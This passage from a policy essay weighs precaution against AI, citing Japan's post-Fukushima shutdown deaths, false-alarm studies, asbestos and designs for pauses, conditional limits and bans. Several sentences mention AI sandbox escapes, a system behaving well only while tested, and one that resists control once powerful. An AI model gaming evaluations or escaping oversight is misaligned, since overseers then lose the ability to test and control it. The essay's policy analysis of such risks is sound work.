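Most estimates of extinction risk from AI are far from tiny, but they cover all AI development over many years, while a court usually considers one defendant and its next model. If a 5 percent risk were spread evenly over 100 major models, each would account for about 1 in 2,000. A judge could dismiss every case because the harm was too unlikely, and the total risk would still be 5 percent. This is a good reason to have a legislature or regulator address the total risk.

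### Precautions that killed people, and warnings that came true

The clearest evidence that a halt can do serious harm comes from Japan, which shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and replaced their output largely with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that people responded by using less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather, when heating protects health. The economists estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014. Their data covered only the 21 largest cities, home to 28 percent of the population, so the national total was probably higher.

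They point out that this is more than the number of people the accident itself killed. But the shutdown could not undo those deaths, so the figure should be compared with the deaths the shutdown prevented by making another accident less likely. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the shutdown would have had to prevent about 320 a year. If another accident would have killed 10,000 people, its yearly chance would have had to be above 3.2 percent. That seems too high for most of the reactors, though perhaps not for the few most exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis. Closing only those would have caused far fewer deaths.

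Japan gave up electricity that people were already using to heat their homes, while the freeze on new AI models that the four nonprofits want would leave existing systems running. The victims of a freeze would be people whom a better model would have saved. Far more people could die than died in Japan, but nobody could identify them afterward with this kind of study.

Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite pattern in *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms* (2013), a chapter in a report for the European Environment Agency. They reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, in which governments supposedly regulated a danger that did not exist. They accepted only four:

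- the mass vaccination against swine flu in the United States in 1976, when the expected pandemic never came;
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, which caused cancer in rats by a process that does not occur in people;
- restrictions on irradiated food, as far as consumers' health was concerned;
- the response to southern corn leaf blight, a disease that destroyed much of the American crop in 1970 but did not return in force.

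The chapter is a useful corrective to lists of scares that people copy from one another without checking. In many of the 88 cases the danger turned out to be real, and in others no government had regulated anything. But four out of 88 is not the error rate of precaution, because the cases are critics' examples rather than a random sample of regulations. Critics presumably chose the best examples they knew, which strengthens the chapter's point, though critics can also be careless.

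Hansen and Tickner's classification is more of a problem. They put cases in which scientists still disagreed into a separate category, "the jury is still out", and did not count them as false alarms. That is fair to a regulator who acted on an open question. But evidence can hardly ever prove that a feared catastrophe was impossible, so a mistaken ban on superintelligence might stay in that category forever. They also excluded cases in which the danger was real but the precaution created another one. Japan's shutdown would probably be one of these, because radiation does kill people. Their count therefore measures how often the danger was imaginary, not how often the response did more harm than good, so even a generous reading of it doesn't answer Neidell and his colleagues.

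Acting late has also done enormous harm. British factory inspectors warned about asbestos in 1898, and Britain banned the last common type in 1999. The European Environment Agency's earlier report, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), cites an estimate that the Netherlands could have avoided about 34,000 victims by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. By 1965 scientists had good reason to suspect that asbestos caused a rare cancer, but had not proved the link. However, the agency chose asbestos because the warning proved correct. Neither past cases of acting late nor past false alarms show which of today's warnings a government should believe.

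Asbestos also killed slowly enough for governments to learn from the first deaths. Some forecasters expect a similar warning with AI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Some panelists thought such an event would lead governments to act before anything much worse happened. That may well be true of cyberattacks, but the prospect is less reassuring if the danger comes from a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control.

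### A pause, a condition and a ban

The size of the risk that justifies a halt depends heavily on how long the halt lasts, and a short pause needs the least justification. Even if superintelligence were ready today and would save everybody, about 0.75 percent of the people now alive would die during a one-year wait. The pause would still be worthwhile for people now alive if it lowered the chance of extinction by slightly less than one percentage point, for example from 5 percent to 4.2 percent. AI can't yet save everybody, so a pause would lead to fewer avoidable deaths than this.

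But a pause reduces the risk only if somebody uses the time well. OpenAI spent its 11 days in September finding and fixing ways out of its sandboxes. If everyone just waits for a pause to end, it may even increase the danger. Bostrom warns that capability could jump suddenly after a pause if computers and training methods keep improving during it. He also warns that pausing too early may make people unwilling to accept another pause when they need it.

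A conditional limit lets development continue once a system meets a safety standard. Its great advantage is that nobody has to agree on the overall chance of extinction first. Bostrom models a version in which society launches quickly if tests go well and waits if they go badly, and finds that this works better than a fixed date. He thinks such a rule may be better in theory than a moratorium, but hard to write precisely.

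The quality of the tests then matters most. In Bostrom's model, the chance of failing a test equals the chance of catastrophe, so a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would pass nine times out of ten. Real tests could be better or worse, and an AI system that detects that it is being tested might behave well only during the test. A regulator could partly compensate for these weaknesses by requiring many different tests and giving outside experts full access, as the European rules allow.

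An open-ended ban needs by far the strongest case, because it gives up all the benefits of AI for as long as it lasts. On Jones's assumptions, it makes sense if the risk will stay above about 5 percent, or above 29 percent if AI would double lifespans. Someone who expects safety research to succeed eventually should want a long pause instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which supports a ban, acknowledges that it would also have to be worldwide, since otherwise China or another country could continue developing AI.

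Bostrom describes how a pause could become a ban without anyone intending it. Each time the date for resuming arrives, the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, and their successors may feel the same. Supporters of a ban fear the opposite, that a pause will expire on schedule before the problem is solved. Lawmakers have to decide whether a halt should end or continue by default. If it lapses after two years unless Congress renews it, its supporters have to win every renewal vote, whereas opponents of a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose would have to win only one vote to repeal it.
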